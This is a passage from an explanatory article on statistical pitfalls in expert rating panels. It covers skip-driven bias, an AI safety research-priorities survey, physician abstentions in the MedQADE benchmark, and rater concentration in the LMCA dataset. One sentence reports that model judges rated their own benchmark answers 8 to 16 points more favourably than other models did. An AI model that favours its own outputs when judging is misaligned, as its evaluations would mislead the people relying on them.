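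### A high skip rate proves nothing by itself

If the fifteen experts who skipped topic B would also have averaged 0.80, the bias in its average would be zero despite a skip rate of 75%. Large surveys of the public suggest that this often happens.

*Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. About half of married people living in two-person households should be women, so the researchers measured each survey's bias by how far the share of women in this group strayed from half. Response rates fell over the period (from 61% to 51% in the European Social Survey), but bias did not grow, and the researchers found no clear link between a survey's response rate and its bias.

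In a 1988 formula by the statistician Bethlehem, non-response bias equals the covariance between each person's probability of responding and their answer, divided by the average probability of responding. A lower response rate therefore increases the bias from a given nonzero covariance, but causes no bias if the covariance is zero.

Other evidence is more mixed. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between non-response and bias. It also describes a poll with a 25% response rate that matched a more thorough poll with a 50% rate on 77 of 84 items. But Jabkowski and colleagues also cite a later review of 69 papers that found less bias where response rates were higher.

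These results offer only modest reassurance about expert panels. Jabkowski and colleagues note that their measure covers only sex and that the surveys they studied were well run, with response rates that were not very low. Sex may also have little to do with whether people answer a general survey, whereas an expert's opinion of a research area is probably closely related to whether she rates it.

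A closer parallel comes from the National Research Council's review. Researchers used a US time-use survey to estimate how many people volunteer, but volunteers were more likely to answer surveys, so the estimates were too high. The same was true within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments couldn't remove the bias. People who care about a research area are likewise more inclined to fill in an unpaid questionnaire about it.

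### Pooling ratings across topics

Studies often report an overall average as well as the topic averages. The obvious way to compute it is to average all the ratings together, which weights each topic by how many people rated it. In the two-topic example, topic A has 18 of the 23 ratings, so it gets 78% of the weight, and the pooled average is 0.64.

The weights can also change even if the experts' opinions don't. If the study is repeated and 15 experts rate B instead of five, with their ratings still averaging 0.80, the pooled average rises to 0.69. Someone comparing the two rounds would see an improvement, although the average for each topic is unchanged.

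Averaging within each topic first and then weighting the topics equally solves this problem, but it doesn't remove the bias within topics. Here it gives 0.70, which is further from the panel's true overall mean of 0.58 than the pooled figure was, because it gives B's inflated average more weight. An equal-weight average is still easier to interpret, since the reader knows the weights.

### The survey of AI research priorities

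The survey by O'Brien and colleagues illustrates these problems in a real ranking. Respondents scored each research area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant agreement that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). Tractability meant agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied each area's two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the areas by it.

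Before working out how full the rating grid is, it is worth checking what the survey's 546 "assessments" are. The word could mean single scores, or it could mean one expert's answers about one area. The 76 ranked areas have 505 importance ratings and 492 tractability ratings, or 997 in total, so 546 must count each expert once per area. (The report gives a mean of 5.2 in its sentence on how many people completed assessments. That is the average number of assessments per area. The average respondent assessed about ten areas.)

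Counted that way, the assessments fill 9.8% of the grid's cells if it has a row for each of the 53 respondents, or 1% if it has a row for each of the 515 people invited.

The ratings are spread very unevenly across areas. The most-rated area, on detecting hidden capabilities in AI models, has 16 ratings on each question, while eight areas have only three importance ratings each. The five most-rated areas supply 74 importance ratings, about three times as many as those eight areas combined. O'Brien and colleagues averaged each area separately, so this imbalance doesn't distort their ranking the way it would distort a pooled average.

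The researchers left out another 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on at least one question. Those areas included all 24 in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. The researchers had spread their invitations roughly evenly across categories and later contacted 45 more experts to fill gaps, so the imbalance came mostly from who replied and what they chose to rate.

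Dropping such areas is reasonable, because an average of one or two ratings is very unreliable. But the ranking then doesn't show whether experts consider privacy research a low priority. Dropping areas also reduces the number that are ranked. O'Brien and colleagues describe all the areas in their multi-agent category as in the top 30 "out of 105 total", but only 76 areas had a rank, so the top 30 is the top 39% of ranked areas, not the top 29%.

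### Noise at both ends of the ranking

Some of the ranking's oddities would arise even if each area's raters were drawn at random from the panel. Averages of a few ratings vary more than averages of many, so areas with few ratings tend to rank at the top or the bottom.

The Gates Foundation made this mistake when it put large sums into small schools, according to an account by Howard Wainer that Gelman (2016) repeats. The schools with the best test results were small, but so were those with the worst, because a few pupils can change a small school's average a lot. Gelman (2005) says that most of his students get a similar example about cancer rates wrong every year.

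The eight areas with three importance ratings fit the pattern.

| Rank out of 76 | Area | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How new capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 |
| 12 | How language models reason | 5.00 |
| 68 | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 |
| 70 | Limits of transformers | 2.33 |
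| 74 | Double descent and overparameterisation | 2.00 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 |

The highest and lowest importance averages in the survey, 5.00 and 2.00, come from this group. The five areas with the most ratings average between 3.80 and 4.38 and rank between 6th and 25th.

An area rated by only three people can easily average a perfect 5.00 by chance. If half of all experts would give an area a 5 and the other half a 4, three experts chosen at random would all give it a 5 one time in eight, while sixteen would do so about once in 65,000.

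First place depends on a single missing answer. If an expert who rated only the top area's tractability had also rated its importance a 4, the area's average importance would have been 4.75 and its promise score 20.19, just below the second-place area's 20.22.

Factors other than chance also affect the rankings in the table. The four areas on deep learning theory, ranked 68, 74, 75 and 76, make up one complete category, and each has exactly three ratings on both questions. The same three people probably rated all four. If they happened to be harsh, they would have lowered the scores of the whole category. The areas ranked 1, 12 and 70 also share a category. The table's eight rows therefore provide far fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence. Some low-ranked areas also have more ratings, such as control theory, which ranks 72nd with 11 importance ratings.

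Selection bias changes differently from noise as ratings accumulate. The table below shows this for a panel made up of the 515 people invited. It is based on two illustrative assumptions: the panel's ratings have a standard deviation of one point, and the people who rate an area score it half a point higher on average than those who skip it would.

| Number who rated | Typical error from chance | Bias from selection |
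|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 53 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Going from 3 raters to 16 more than halves the noise but barely reduces the bias, since 97% of the panel still hasn't rated the area. If O'Brien and colleagues had recruited several times as many volunteers of the same sort, the extreme scores would probably have moved towards the middle and the ranking would have become more stable, though possibly in the wrong order.

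Statistical methods for noisy rankings usually deal only with chance error. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) uses a theoretical model that assumes the number of observations in each place is unrelated to the true value there. This assumption is doubtful when experts choose what to rate, because an area that many people think important is likely to attract more researchers, and so more raters.

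### Would a uniform bias cancel out?

O'Brien and colleagues recognised that experts might favour their own research areas. They asked people to rate areas matching their expertise partly to "reduce respondent bias by making it more uniform across areas". The idea is that if every area is rated by experts who favour it, their bias raises all the scores by a similar amount and the ranking stays the same.

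A ranking is easier to interpret when all experts rate their own field than when insiders rate some fields and outsiders rate others. The bias then has the same source in every field, but the ranking can still be wrong if the size of the bias differs between fields.

Groves and Couper work out what that requires. Let k be an area's skip rate and d the gap between the people who rated it and the people who didn't. The bias in the difference between two areas' averages is

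k₁d₁ − k₂d₂

If the skip rates are equal, the biases cancel only if the gaps are equal too. If the gaps are equal but not zero, they cancel only if the skip rates are equal. (Unequal skip rates and unequal gaps could offset each other exactly, but only by luck.)

Differences in skip rates are the smaller problem here. Among the 53 respondents, 70% gave no importance rating for the most-rated area and 94% gave none for the areas with three ratings. If raters and skippers differed by the same half point on average in every area, the biases would be 0.35 and 0.47 points. The difference of 0.12 is enough to swap areas with similar averages, but not to move an area from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Among all 515 people invited, the skip rates are 97% and 99%, so the difference in bias almost disappears.

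The bigger worry is whether the gaps are equal. That would require the people who chose to rate deep learning theory to overrate it, compared with everyone else, by as much as the people who chose to rate weapons-related testing overrate that. Nothing in the design makes this likely, and in the philosophers' results, specialists differed from their colleagues by very different amounts and in both directions. Specialists in deep learning theory may well work on it for reasons unrelated to severe harm, and so feel no urge to score it highly on that question. This can't be checked from the survey, because it doesn't record what people outside each area think.

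The rating scale also limits how uniform the gaps can be. If outsiders would give an area an average of 4.8, its enthusiasts can rate it at most 0.2 higher. A gap of half a point in every area is possible only if outsiders would give each area an average of 4.5 or less. An area with broad support would therefore gain less from enthusiasm than one with a small, devoted following.

Even a uniform bias can change this ranking, because an area's promise score is its importance multiplied by its tractability. Adding half a point to importance raises the promise score by half of the area's tractability, so more tractable areas gain more. One example is the pair of areas ranked 43rd and 44th, on better ways of eliciting human preferences and on controlling access to model weights.

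| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Promise with importance 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting human preferences | 3.60 | 3.67 | 13.20 | 11.37 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 11.69 |

If every area's importance were half a point too high, removing that identical error would swap them.

A uniform bias can also change which areas pass a fixed threshold. O'Brien and colleagues call an area promising if it averages at least 4 on both questions, and 15 areas in their full results do. If every average were a quarter of a point too high, only six of the 15 would still qualify after correction. This matters to a funder deciding whether an area is worth supporting at all, not just whether it beats another one.

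Comparisons within a category are more reliable, because respondents who chose a category saw all of its areas. Among those who chose the category on overseeing advanced AI, ten rated the importance of debate, in which AI models argue with each other in front of a human judge, and ten rated training models on feedback from other AI systems. Debate averaged 4.10 and training on AI feedback averaged 3.10. The two groups were probably largely the same people, so enthusiasm for the category as a whole should affect both scores about equally. But a researcher who works on debate may still favour it over the other areas, which would bias the comparison.

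O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They had hoped for more than 53 respondents, they say the concentration of machine learning academics may have skewed the results towards topics popular in that field, and they ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. Their recommendations to funders are firmer. They advise funding tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems and work on multi-agent systems, which they describe as areas of strong expert consensus. But no ranked area with "multi-agent" in its name has more than seven importance ratings.

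For future surveys, they suggest recruiting more widely, or asking respondents to name their research areas and using the answers in the analysis. Naming the areas would let an analyst compare insiders with outsiders, but only if some outsiders rate each area. Very few would do so in a survey that keeps encouraging people to stay within their own fields.

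## What skipping does to agreement and reference labels

Teams that collect expert ratings usually report how often their experts agreed, and readers tend to take high agreement as a sign that the ratings are reliable. Agreement between two experts can be measured only on items they both rated. If they skip the items they find hard, the agreement figure describes only the easier items, even when the benchmark uses labels for every item.

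### How agreement statistics handle blanks

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 AI answers is correct. They agree on 90% of the 80 answers about familiar topics and 60% of the 20 about unfamiliar ones, so their overall agreement is (72 + 12) / 100 = 84%. If at least one of them skips each unfamiliar answer, those 20 answers drop out of the calculation and agreement rises to 90%, although neither rater has become better at judging.

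Percentage agreement also includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each rater kept the same proportion of "correct" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

An answer that either rater skips is left out of both pₒ and pₑ, so skipping can move kappa and percentage agreement in opposite directions. This happens if the two raters gave the following verdicts and each was the harsher one in half of their disagreements.

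| Answers | Both say correct | Both say incorrect | They disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 familiar | 68 | 4 | 8 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 20 unfamiliar | 2 | 10 | 8 | 60% | 0.05 |
| All 100 | 70 | 14 | 16 | 84% | 0.53 |

Skipping the unfamiliar answers raises agreement from 84% to 90% but lowers kappa from 0.53 to 0.44. The raters call nearly all the familiar answers correct, so they would often agree on those by chance, which kappa discounts. If half of each rater's verdicts in both groups had been "correct", kappa would have risen with agreement, from 0.68 to 0.80.

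Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and an incomplete grid, so it is a common choice for panels with skips:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. Each item counts in proportion to its number of ratings, so an item with five ratings has two and a half times the weight of an item with two. An item with a single rating drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. The formula still works when ratings are missing, but it does not estimate what they would have been.

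The three neurology items in the invented grid show the consequences. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a pass, and the table gives the share of physician pairs who agree.

| Item | If nobody had skipped | Pairs agreeing | Surviving ratings | Pairs agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 3 pass, 2 fail | 40% | 2 fail | 100% |
| N2 | 1 pass, 4 fail | 60% | 1 pass, 3 fail | 50% |
| N3 | 4 pass, 1 fail | 60% | 4 pass, 1 fail | 60% |
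| Alpha for all three | | 0.125 | | 0.333 |

N1 had the most disagreement of the three, but it looks unanimous because everyone who would have passed it skipped it. The skip on N2 made agreement look lower, because the neurologist who skipped it would have sided with the majority. Overall, the skips more than double alpha.

An analyst can also count "undecided" as a label. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), which tests a system for auditing the add-on skills that AI agents use, reports agreement both with and without the undecided findings. Two annotators labelled 150 of the system's findings and gave the same label to 115 (76.7%). At least one annotator was undecided on 28. Among the 122 findings on which both reached a decision, they agreed on 110 (90.2%).

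The five extra agreements in the higher count must be findings on which both annotators were undecided. If a shared "undecided" counted as a failure to agree on a verdict, agreement would be 110 out of 150, or 73.3%. All three percentages correctly describe the same labels, but a reader who saw only the 90.2% would not know that it leaves out nearly a fifth of the sample.

### Physicians who abstained

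MedQADE has a much larger set of recorded skips. All ten of its physicians received the 200 core questions, but two received each of the other 3,600. Each question has five AI answers, so there are 19,000 answers to label.

Besides judging the answers, the physicians rated each question as easy (0), medium (1) or hard (2). Philipp and colleagues used the average of these ratings to sort the questions into four tiers, then calculated each physician's abstention rate within each tier.

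| Average difficulty | Questions | Median physician's abstention rate | Range for the middle half of physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1,802 | 2.68% | 0.81% to 4.12% |
| Above 0.5, up to 1 | 1,266 | 4.73% | 1.60% to 12.73% |
| Above 1, up to 1.5 | 572 | 5.97% | 2.93% to 33.04% |
| Above 1.5 | 160 | 13.74% | 7.48% to 41.33% |

The median abstention rate is about five times higher in the hardest tier than in the easiest, but physicians also differ widely. In the hardest tier, roughly a quarter of the panel abstained on at least 40% of answers, while another quarter abstained on fewer than 8%. The labels for hard questions therefore depend more on the physicians who rarely abstained. Those physicians may have known more or been more willing to guess, and we can't tell which from abstention rates alone.

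Some of the rise in abstentions with difficulty may come from how the tiers were built. Most questions have difficulty ratings from only two or three physicians, and the panel agreed poorly about difficulty (alpha was 0.208 on the core). A physician who doesn't know a field might rate a question as hard and then abstain on all five answers. Her rating pushes the question into a higher tier, where her abstentions raise the abstention rate. An analyst could avoid this, at least in the core, by sorting each physician's questions by the other physicians' difficulty ratings.

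The breakdown of abstentions is also by difficulty, not by medical specialty. Most of the panel worked in neurology, so it would be useful to know whether the physicians abstained more in other fields, such as dermatology. Abstentions could rise with difficulty whether or not they did.

Physicians agreed much more about correctness than about difficulty. In the core, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612 and an alpha of 0.598. Philipp and colleagues calculated kappa separately for each of the 45 pairs, using only answers that both physicians had judged, and weighted every pair equally. If two physicians each abstained independently on 40% of a set of answers, they would both have judged only 36% of it, but their kappa would count as much as that of a pair who had judged every answer.

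The physicians' results also show how chance affects percentage agreement. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.618 compared with 0.656. The physicians rejected most of the small model's answers, so they would often have agreed about them by chance.

### When one vote sets the label

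With ten physicians, abstentions usually leave plenty of votes from which to take a majority label. With two, they can leave just one.

The table shows the possibilities for a question outside the core. If any answer lacked a majority, the tenth physician voted on all five.

| Votes of the two primary physicians | Initial label | Label if the tenth physician also votes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, correct | Correct | Correct, whatever the tenth vote is |
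| Correct, incorrect | None | The tenth physician's verdict |
| Correct, abstain | Correct | Correct if the tenth physician agrees, otherwise none |
| Abstain, abstain | None | The tenth physician's verdict, resting on one vote |

In the third row, a single vote counts as a majority. The published counts show that this happened. The two primary physicians left 2,770 answers without a majority, and the tenth physician's votes settled 2,537 of them. But those votes also produced 120 new ties among answers that already had a label. A third vote can create a tie only if the existing label rested on one vote, with the other primary physician having abstained or left no usable rating. If both had agreed, the third vote would have made the result 3–0 or 2–1.

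There were probably many more than 120 single-vote labels. The physicians disagreed about 16% of the time in the core. If the tenth physician disagreed with single-vote labels at the same rate, 120 ties would imply about 750 such labels among the questions the tenth physician saw. On other questions, a physician may have abstained while the remaining votes still gave all five answers a majority. Those questions would not have gone to the tenth physician, so their single-vote labels would have stood. Their number depends on how the abstentions were distributed. If each primary physician abstained independently on 5% of answers, about 9.5% of answers outside the core would start with just one vote.

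A single vote is considerably weaker evidence than two that agree. If every physician is right 85% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a label from one physician will be wrong 15% of the time, and a label two physicians agree on about 3% of the time. Forcing the abstaining physician to vote would help less than these figures suggest, because she would often be guessing. If she were right only 60% of the time, a label that she and the other physician agreed on would still be wrong 10.5% of the time. A rule requiring two votes for every label would instead have sent the answer to the tenth physician.

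Agreement statistics can't reveal this weakness, because an answer with one vote has no pair of ratings to compare. Kappa and alpha exclude it, but it keeps its label, and a model that contradicts that label loses as much credit as one that contradicts a label backed by ten physicians. MedQADE's agreement statistics also come only from the core, which has about 5% of the questions. Philipp and colleagues plan to release the individual annotations, which would let users count the votes behind each label.

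Of the 19,000 answers, 374 (2.0%) ended up without a label and were left out of the analyses that needed one. Answers to hard questions were excluded more often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the five models, the exclusions removed 1.1% of answers in the easiest tier and 7.5% in the hardest. Its accuracy was 75.9% in the easiest tier and 47.3% in the hardest, so the exclusions probably raise its overall measured accuracy, but the effect must be small because so few answers are missing.

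### Physicians who abstain and models that don't

One purpose of the core was to test whether a language model could replace physicians as a judge of other models' answers. Philipp and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions as the physicians, including the option to abstain, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of the ten physicians. For a human reference point, they compared each physician's verdicts with the majority view of the other nine.

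The physicians' average kappa on this test was 0.709, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694. The physicians' average is higher than their pairwise kappa of 0.612 because the majority judgement of nine physicians varies less than any one colleague's. The confidence intervals for the model and the physicians overlap, but Philipp and colleagues rightly say this does not show that the two are equivalent.

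The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the next best, GPT-5.4 Mini, didn't abstain on any of the 19,000 answers. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The other two, Gemma 3 4B (6.41%) and Qwen3-4B (4.23%), had the lowest kappas, 0.327 and 0.444. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest, so its abstentions don't seem to reflect the kind of difficulty that physicians noticed.

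Physicians and models are therefore scored on different sets of answers. A physician's score leaves out the answers she declined to judge, while Gemini 3 Flash is scored on every answer that has a label. Physicians agreed with the majority on 88.3% of the answers they judged, and the model on 87.8%. If physicians abstained on 5% of the core and would have matched the majority on only 70% of those answers, their agreement across the full set would be 87.4%, slightly below the model's.

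Ties favour the model. If the panel splits 5–5 on an answer, there is no ten-physician majority, so the model's score excludes that answer. The answer still counts towards the physicians' scores, which compare each physician with the majority of the other nine. Those nine split 5–4 against her, so all ten physicians are scored as disagreeing. The core has 21 unlabelled answers out of 1,000. If they are all ties, removing them would raise the physicians' average agreement to about 90%.

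Either effect could be larger than the half-point gap between the physicians and the model. A fairer comparison would score each held-out physician and the model against the same nine colleagues, using only the answers that physician judged. The analyst could then separately report the model's score on the answers that physician skipped.

The best models never abstain, but filling the physicians' blanks with a model's verdicts would introduce that model's biases. Five of the nine model judges had also supplied the answers for the benchmark, and four of those five rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did.

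### The effective number of raters

A panel's size says little about how many people its ratings really come from. If five experts receive 20 neurology items, and one rates all 20 while the others rate five each, the first expert has supplied half of the 40 ratings. The effective number of raters expresses this imbalance. If pᵢ is the share of ratings that expert i supplied, it is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

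The sum in the denominator is the chance that two ratings, drawn at random with replacement, come from the same person. If five experts supply equal shares of the ratings, the effective number of raters is 5. In the neurology example, the sum is 0.25 + 4 × 0.0156 = 0.3125, so the effective number is 3.2.

The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset is much more concentrated, with ratings from six people. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how well models judge arguments on questions with no accessible right answer, such as whether utilitarianism is true. They collected short texts that take a position and critiques of those positions, and rated each critique from 0 to 1 on features such as clarity, correctness and overall quality.

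| Rater | Ratings | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 946 | 64.9% | 0.421 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 211 | 14.5% | 0.021 |
| Alexander Kastner | 130 | 8.9% | 0.008 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 7.1% | 0.005 |
| Lukas Gloor | 43 | 2.9% | 0.001 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 25 | 1.7% | 0.000 |
| Total | 1,458 | 100% | 0.456 |

Dividing 1 by 0.456 gives about 2.2 effective raters out of six. The group divided the work unevenly, with Cooper as the main rater and the others rating smaller parts of the dataset, so the imbalance is not evidence that anyone skipped items. But an analyst who saw only the ratings would find the same imbalance if five of the six had skipped most of the list.

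LMCA has since grown to 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so she supplied about 68% of the ratings. No matter how the rest are divided, the effective number of raters is at most 2.2.

The effective number of raters describes a whole dataset, and individual labels may have less support than it suggests. MedQADE's ten physicians did fairly similar amounts of work, so the benchmark has nearly ten effective raters, but most of its labels rest on two or three people at most. LMCA has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, which leaves only 679 ratings beyond the first for each argument. At least 782 arguments (54%) were therefore rated by only one person.

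When only one person rates an item, the reference score can depend heavily on who that person is. One text in LMCA argues that a lack of money doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only outside interference can do that. A critique replies that someone born without legs is no freer to walk than someone whose legs the government removed at birth. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and the three other raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The average is 0.63, but if this had been one of the arguments that only Cooper rated, its reference score would have been 0.35.

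Even when a rater enters a score, it can hide an inability to judge. Under the LMCA rubric, raters give a critique 0.5 for correctness if all of it is too unclear to assess, but the same score can also mean that half of its statements are wrong. Cooper and colleagues reduce this problem in one of their measures of model performance by comparing only the clarity and overall scores when the human rater scored a critique below 0.5 for clarity. The low clarity score partly serves as an "I can't judge this" option, if the analyst knows to look for it.

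### Estimating how well a perfect model could score

If the reference ratings contain human error, even a perfect model would not match them exactly. A benchmark therefore needs an estimate of its ceiling, the score a perfect model would get, and that estimate requires several people to rate the same items.

For LMCA, Cooper and colleagues drew a random set of 52 critiques. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all of them, while Gloor rated the first 43 and Finnveden the first 23. None could see the others' initial ratings, and Cooper did not know which critiques belonged to the set. The group then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument about the critique itself, not because they were outnumbered.

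Cooper and colleagues treated the average of the post-discussion ratings as an approximation of the truth and scored it against Cooper's own ratings, as if a model had produced it. On their main measure of error, where 0 is a perfect match, the average scored 0.126 against her initial ratings and 0.079 against her double-checked ratings. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, scored 0.206 against her initial ratings. So the model had room to improve, but much of its apparent error would have remained even if it had judged every critique perfectly.

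The critiques in this set were drawn at random, so the raters could not inflate their agreement by picking the ones they found easy. Twenty minutes on an argument outside one's field is a lot to ask of a volunteer, but 52 arguments is a manageable number. However, a small set gives imprecise estimates, and the margin of error on the 0.126 was 0.029.

The group also compared GPT-5 with each of the three most active additional raters, using the critiques that both the rater and Cooper had rated. Lower numbers mean a closer match to Cooper's initial ratings.

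| Additional rater | Critiques rated | Rater's error | GPT-5's error on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

This handles empty cells better than the MedQADE comparison does, because each row compares the person and the model on exactly the same critiques. It still doesn't show how a rater would have done on the critiques they never rated.

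The current version of LMCA uses a simpler score, which, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate the score's ceiling at about 85, based on roughly 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently.

Such a ceiling depends on how many people rated each argument. Suppose a perfect judge's scores would correlate at 0.85 with any one expert's ratings. If the experts' errors were independent, the judge's scores would correlate at about 0.96 with the average of four experts' ratings. The set used to estimate the ceiling has at least four ratings per argument, but more than half of the arguments in LMCA have only one, so a ceiling for the whole of LMCA has to account for this.

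Errors that the raters share don't lower their agreement, so they don't lower the estimated ceiling either. The six raters may share assumptions about decision theory or AI risk that philosophers elsewhere would reject. Discussion among the six often resolved misreadings, but it was unlikely to expose assumptions that none of them questioned.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index and ACCoRD

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, weighted at 60%, with DTBench and ACCoRD, weighted at 20% each. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Cooper checked them all. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For instance, a model that gives one claim a 30% probability shouldn't give a 40% probability to that claim and another both being true.

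ACCoRD uses experts differently from LMCA and MedQADE. Its labels follow from logic, so nobody has to rate the model's answers. Instead, people decide beforehand whether each consistency rule is sound. Models generated nearly 14,000 rules, and an automated process screened them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567, about 4% of the total, and only those count towards the index.

Their announcement doesn't include skip rates for this check, by topic or overall, or the number of rules they examined and rejected. If the checkers skipped rules they found hard to assess, the approved set would over-represent topics where consistency is easy to recognise. Models' scores would still be accurate for those 567 rules, but they might be higher than the same models' scores on sound rules from the rest of the list.

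The announcement does record blanks left by the models being tested. GPT-4 refused to fully answer 18% of ACCoRD items, and Cooper and colleagues mark its score as based on partial data. Claude Fable 5 also refused some questions, for which they substituted answers from Claude Opus 5, the model with the highest score on the index in August 2026 (73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91). Fable 5's published score therefore partly reflects Opus 5's answers. It is a reasonable estimate for someone who would switch to Opus 5 after a refusal, but it doesn't show how Fable 5 would have answered the questions it refused.

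## Detecting non-random skipping in ratings already collected

A finished rating grid shows which experts left which cells empty. An analyst can use this to find out whether skipping varied with the topic, the experts' backgrounds or the ratings they gave elsewhere. The grid alone can't show whether skipping also varied with the ratings they withheld, because those ratings aren't in it.

### Skip rates by topic, item and expert

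The analyst should start by counting skips, excluding items that a rater was never offered and ratings that were lost. Suppose a study offers twenty cardiologists and twenty neurologists 50 items about the heart and 50 about the nervous system, and they skip the following shares.

| | Heart items | Nervous-system items |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 4% | 30% |
| Neurologists | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone | 7% | 17.5% |

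The rows above the bottom one show that only the cardiologists found the nervous-system items harder. As a result, neurologists supply 58% of the ratings on the nervous system and 48% of those on the heart. Read alone, the bottom row suggests that the nervous-system items were harder for the whole panel.

Skip rates for each item help to distinguish a difficult topic from a badly worded question. If specialists who rate nearly everything else in their field skip one item, the problem is probably the item. Skip rates for each expert matter because very different behaviour can produce the same overall rate. The cardiologists' 30% could mean that each of them skipped 15 of the 50 items, or that six of them skipped all 50 and the rest skipped none. In the second case, the study has no ratings from those six experts on the topic.

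### A regression of skipping

With several topics and fields the tables become hard to read, and small cells produce erratic percentages. A logistic regression puts the same comparisons into one model. Let S be 1 if expert i skipped item j and 0 if she rated it. Write t for the item's topic and f for the expert's field:

log [P(S = 1) / P(S = 0)] = β₀ + βₜ + γ_f + δₜ_f + uᵢ + vⱼ

The left side is the log odds of a skip. The random effects uᵢ and vⱼ let each expert and each item have its own level of skipping. They are assumed to follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σᵤ and σᵥ. The values below are calculated as if the percentages in the table were those of a typical expert on a typical item, with cardiologists and heart items as the baseline.

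| Term | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | −3.18 | A cardiologist skips 4% of heart items |
| β for the nervous system | 2.33 | A cardiologist's odds of skipping are 10 times higher on nervous-system items |
| γ for neurologists | 0.98 | On heart items, a neurologist's odds are 2.7 times a cardiologist's |
| δ for neurologists on the nervous system | −3.08 | Neurologists skip their own items far less than the other terms would predict |
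| σᵤ | | How much experts in the same field differ in their readiness to skip |
| σᵥ | | How much items on the same topic differ in how often experts skip them |

Without the interaction δ, the model would predict that neurologists skip 53% of nervous-system items, but they actually skip 5%. A large δ usually means that the mix of raters changes from one topic to the next, so it is the coefficient to examine before comparing topics.

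A large σᵤ means that a few willing experts supply much of the data, and that field doesn't explain why. If physicians' log odds of abstaining are normally distributed, the wide spread of abstention rates in MedQADE's hardest tier corresponds to a σᵤ of about 1.6. A physician one standard deviation above the average would then have roughly five times the average odds. Some of this spread is due to chance, since the tier has only about 212 ratings per physician.

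The analyst can easily extend the model by adding the item's position in the list, the expert's stated confidence or whether she used AI help. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) also gives each item a slope, so that a person's general tendency to respond can matter more for some questions than for others. Small panels limit these extensions. If nobody skipped a heart item, as in the invented grid of five physicians, the estimated coefficient goes to infinity unless the analyst adds a penalty or a prior.

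However large the coefficients are, they describe how skipping varies with things on record, which MAR allows.

### Little's test

The most widely used formal test of missing data comes from a 1988 paper by Roderick Little. It groups people by which items they left blank and checks whether the groups differ on the items they did answer.

Suppose forty physicians all judge one AI answer, and then 23 of them judge a second.

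| Verdict on the first answer | Pass the second | Fail the second | Skip the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 physicians) | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Fail (20 physicians) | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The physicians either judged both answers or skipped the second. Of the 23 who judged both, 15 (65%) had rated the first answer as passing, compared with only five (29%) of the 17 who skipped the second. If skipping were random, the two percentages should be about equal.

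Li (2013), in *Little's test of missing completely at random*, gives the general statistic, which adds up such differences over all the patterns k:

d² = Σₖ nₖ (ȳₖ − μ̂ₖ)ᵀ Σ̂ₖ⁻¹ (ȳₖ − μ̂ₖ)

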